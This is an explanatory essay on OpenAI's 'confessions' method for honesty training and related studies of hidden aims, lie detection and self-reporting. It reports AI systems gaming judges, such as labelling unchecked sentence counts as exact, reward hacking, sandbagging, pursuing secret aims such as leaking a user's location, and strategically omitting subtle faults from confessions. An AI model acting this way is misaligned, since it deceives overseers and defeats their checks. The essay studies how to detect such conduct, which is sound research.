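OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model first answers a request as usual, then receives a further instruction to report on that answer. The model lists every instruction and objective, stated or implied, that the answer should have met. It assesses whether the answer met each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate judge model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. The judge has no answer key, so it relies on the evidence the model gives.

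If x is the request, y the answer and c the confession, there are two rewards:

answer reward = R(x, y)

confession reward = H(x, y, c)

The confession c appears only in H, so an admission in it cannot lower R, the reward for the answer. Training uses R to adjust how the model answers and H to adjust how it confesses.

If developers instead used a single score that gave one point for passing a test and took it away if the model admitted cheating, training would teach the model to deny cheating. Google's training accident, in which a penalty for shortcuts affected the written reasoning, created a similar pressure. With separate rewards, the model keeps its point for the answer whether or not it admits cheating, and it can earn another for an accurate confession.

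The researchers applied this method to a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They used confession training 25% of the time and ordinary task training the rest of the time, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

Even if the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, in which honest reporting is handled by a small add-on that stays inactive while the model does its main work.

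### One letter and its confession

In one experiment, the researchers chose a judge that was bad at counting words. A user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. OpenAI published the example in translation, so readers can't tell from the English text how far off the counts were.

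In its confession, the model assessed the requirements one at a time. It reported that it had described the sport and the chef's first impressions, and quoted phrases from the letter as evidence. It also reported that it had not met the requirement on sentence length, because although it had tried to alternate the lengths and had labelled each sentence, the first one did not appear to have 12 words.

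Suppose each reward is either 1 or 0, and the labels fool the judge that scores the letter.

| What the model reports about sentence length | Answer reward | Confession reward |
|---|---|---|
| The lengths are wrong | 1 | 1 |
| The lengths are right | 1 | 1 if the judge believes it, otherwise 0 |

During training, the model learned to fool the judge of its answers more often. The same weak judge scored its confessions, but these became more accurate. By the end, when the sentence lengths were wrong, the model confessed this nearly 100% of the time.

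### How often the model confessed

OpenAI also ran tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, using tasks unlike those in training. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all its responses, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 40% of responses (an invented figure), it would have failed to confess in 11% of the responses in which it misbehaved.

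*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes 12 tests, including one that asked for a program that would run in essentially no time. In 11 of the tests, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reported that the model confessed to nearly 90% of its rule-breaking in some tests of hacking.

False confessions were fairly common in the five tests for hallucination, which means stating invented facts as if they were true.

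| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to about 95%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but also after about 21% of answers that contained none. A confession was therefore about 4.5 times as likely after a hallucination as after an answer without one. If the odds of a hallucination were even beforehand, a confession would raise its probability to 82%, and the absence of a confession would lower it to 8%.

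### Mistakes the model did not notice

A model can confess only to something it recognises as a failure. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. Confessions are therefore better at revealing something like cynical gaming than something like sincere metric fixation. A Phoenix scheduler who sincerely believed that the next free slot was the patient's desired date would have reported full compliance with the rules.

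A small replication of the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, a far less capable model that anyone can download, supports this explanation. Training made the model's confessions more honest, and they stayed honest when instructions pressed it to look compliant. That honesty collapsed when instructions told it outright to claim full compliance whatever the truth. In further tests on models of several sizes, most of the wrong confessions disappeared when the confession request made the model number every word before reporting. This suggests that many of the models had been wrong about the sentence lengths because they had not counted. The replication was easier than OpenAI's experiment because the instructions asked for the labels in brackets and a program with the true counts scored the confessions.

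A model may also notice a shortcut without regarding it as a failure. In 681 runs of *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, agents took a shortcut that the test's judges counted as reward hacking. In 291 of these runs (43%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. If asked for a confession, such an agent might describe the shortcut accurately and still report that it had met every objective.

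Models seem to admit what they did more readily than why they did it. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), OpenAI told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model appeared to confess less reliably on this test than before. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, found that most of the apparent misses were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. An investigator would have learned little from these reports about whether the model had failed on purpose.

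A confession is also limited by the questions developers think to ask, whereas written reasoning can reveal a problem nobody expected. Barak and colleagues found that an automated monitor was often worse at detecting the influence of things like hints when it used confessions than when it used the reasoning. The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions, because following a hint is not necessarily a violation. Confessions worked even when the model had written no reasoning, so they could be useful if future models write down less of it.

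### Did the model become more honest?

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already tended to report this correctly or not mention misbehaviour. When the model had misbehaved, training mainly made it admit more often that it had failed an objective, and say less often that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened.

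The model may have improved by checking its work more thoroughly, rather than by becoming more honest. Thorough checking could be enough to move it from "unsure" to "failed", whereas greater honesty would mean it stopped denying things it knew to be true. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers, but no obvious reason to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers checked the cases where the untrained model failed to confess and found no deliberate omissions, so there may have been little dishonesty for training to remove.

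The researchers accept that the model already confessed well and that the tests were not designed to make it lie in its confessions. They doubt that it merely learned to satisfy the judge used in training, because that judge rated the general accuracy of each report, while a separate judge in the tests checked for one particular kind of misbehaviour. This is a good argument, but a more thorough model would also satisfy both judges.

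Their word-count experiment is stronger evidence because the model's confessions improved while it was being rewarded for fooling a judge. However, they did not repeat the experiment without confession training. A model that keeps using the same trick might get better at recognising it, even if nobody rewarded it for confessing.

### Training models that had a reason to lie

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested models that had been told to keep a secret. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of these conversations, but in all of them it replied honestly when asked whether its answer had been true.

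The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with an aim it was told not to reveal. In a travel task, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another task, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim. The trained model nearly always admitted to having one, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which is 1 when a test catches every case and raises no false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

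The model confessed to having the aim whether or not it had succeeded, so its admissions are good evidence of what it had been told to do, but not of what it did. Training the model to admit the aim did not stop it from pursuing that aim.

One variation bears on OpenAI's results. GPT-4.1 could already tell, about 99% of the time, whether an answer in these conversations was true. When Li and colleagues supplied the false answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions, it later revealed none of the details of its hidden aims. They suggest that learning to give false answers had made the model less truthful about them, so the training on admissions had more to correct. If so, rewarding a model for confessions it would have made anyway may do little for its honesty, as the objection to OpenAI's method implies.

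Part of the improvement may instead have come from the model becoming less obedient to the developer. After fine-tuning, it followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. The developer had told it to keep the aim secret, so a less obedient model would be more likely to reveal it. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

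Anthropic's researchers tried a range of methods on models in five settings where the models made statements they believed to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that general training in honesty raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 65%. The researchers also tried to create a section of the output that the model would reserve for the truth, which is close to OpenAI's idea of a separate confession. None of these attempts did better than making the model more honest in general. The two companies trained different models in different ways, so OpenAI's version may still work, but its published results do not show that the separate format is what helps.

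### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

Barak and colleagues argue that even if a model can fool the judge of its answers, honesty is usually the "path of least resistance" when another judge grades its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick. It gets more reward on average by using the trick. Confessing afterwards is much easier than solving the problem, because the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the relevant line of code. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, the model does better by confessing as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

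More generally, training favours honesty if

P(judge accepts a full confession) > P(judge accepts a denial or partial confession)

This is plausible for blatant shortcuts. If o3 had confessed to searching METR's scoring software for the correct totals, a judge could have confirmed it by reading the code. It is less plausible for subtle ones. If a model distorted a measurement in a way the judge would notice only 1% of the time, and the explanation was so complicated that the judge would wrongly reject it 5% of the time, a report that omitted the distortion would succeed 99% of the time and a full confession 95%. Training would then favour the omission, perhaps along with an admission of some trivial fault to make the report look thorough. The presentation to Wells Fargo's risk committee similarly gave a true figure for one inquiry and left out the total.

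One remedy is to penalize detected omissions more heavily. In this example, the full confession would score 0.95 on average. If K extra points were deducted for every detected omission, the incomplete report would average 0.99 − 0.01K, so the confession would score higher if K were above 4. OpenAI's researchers have been exploring heavier penalties, and also giving the judge more computing time than the model it assesses. But no penalty helps if the judge never detects the omission. In real use there is no confession reward, so the model would also have to keep confessing as it learned to in training.

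OpenAI presented the method in December 2025 as a small-scale proof of concept. In January 2026 Barak and colleagues hoped to test it at a larger scale. Because the judge needs no answer key, developers could add confessions to all of a model's ordinary training tasks, so that the model would not learn to be candid only in situations that look like safety tests.

### The tip line

Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in, though they note that the model, unlike a caller to a real tip line, keeps the proceeds. Jackie Boyce in Atlanta and Claudia Ponce de Leon at Wells Fargo reported other people's conduct without being asked. Boyce received a reprimand and Ponce de Leon lost her job. The model reports its own conduct because someone asks it to, and training rewards it for doing so. Its report is also not anonymous, since the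 developer knows which answer it concerns. The model is more like the Atlanta teachers who confessed after Georgia's governors promised that truthful witnesses would not face prosecution.

A whistleblower's report is persuasive partly because few people would invent an accusation that might get them fired. A model takes no such risk when it confesses falsely, and the judge may even reward the false confession by mistake. But a developer can learn more from the absence of a confession than an investigator can from an employee's silence, because the developer can ask for a report after every answer. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the absence of a confession was good evidence that the answer contained no hallucination. It would be much weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken a subtle shortcut of the kind that training might teach it to leave out of its confessions.

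A developer that promises not to punish confessions also has to keep that promise later. OpenAI keeps the admission from affecting the answer's reward, but a developer could still collect the admissions and use them to train the model not to misbehave. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this would favour models that hide their misbehaviour as well as models that behave well. Similarly, if Georgia had prosecuted the first teachers who told the truth, later witnesses would have had good reason to keep quiet.

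### Awareness or a learned label

A model's confession might draw on something it registered while working, or it might be a judgment it makes afterwards by reading its answer much as another model would. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) describes teaching agents to flag their own misbehaviour as a habit, without trying to make them more honest.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues provides the best evidence that the model learns more than how to label answers. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so that its apparent belief differed from the truth. Training it to describe its answers according to the truth mostly did not make it more honest about hidden aims, but training it to describe them according to its own belief brought back much of the effect. If the model had only been learning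 to label answers correctly, the first version should have worked at least as well. The effect seems to have depended on the report matching something the model itself represented as true.

But the fine-tuned model could also report on work it had not done. Li and colleagues gave it records of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, and questioned it as if they were its own. It was only slightly worse at detecting a hidden aim than with its own work, though considerably worse at giving the details. The records included the secret instructions, so a careful reader could have found the aim there. Barak and colleagues point out that a model reporting on its own work can also draw on internal activity it never wrote down, but they had not yet tested how much this improves its confessions.

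Models asked to confess can also invent things to confess to. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned models that had learned from teacher models with hidden quirks, along with a control model whose teacher had none. The control model still confessed, in specific and sinister-sounding terms, to maximising engagement and collecting data. The details depended largely on how the question was worded. In *Wong Sun*, the U.S. Supreme Court required outside corroboration for a confession, and that requirement seems equally sensible here.

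Training a model to recognise lies may not teach it a general sense of its own honesty either. Research published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2026 found that on unfamiliar kinds of lies, models fine-tuned as lie detectors barely did better than models that were simply asked. Larger models that were simply asked often did better than the fine-tuned ones. The models in such experiments may not always be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still represent it as blue, might now represent it as green, or might just have learned to produce the sentence. Researchers examined seven families of models trained to behave in such ways and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the model still held the true belief.

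Apparent remorse is even weaker evidence. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models that act abashed when someone points out that they oversold their work, then do it again. A model that does this may simply have learned what an apology looks like, whereas a person might be insincere or weak-willed.

A confession is better evidence of a model's awareness of a problem if the model noted the same problem before it answered. In the chef's letter example, the model noted that its counts might not be exact, labelled the sentences as though the counts were exact, and later admitted that the counts were wrong. It wrote the note before anyone asked for a confession, so the request cannot have prompted the note.
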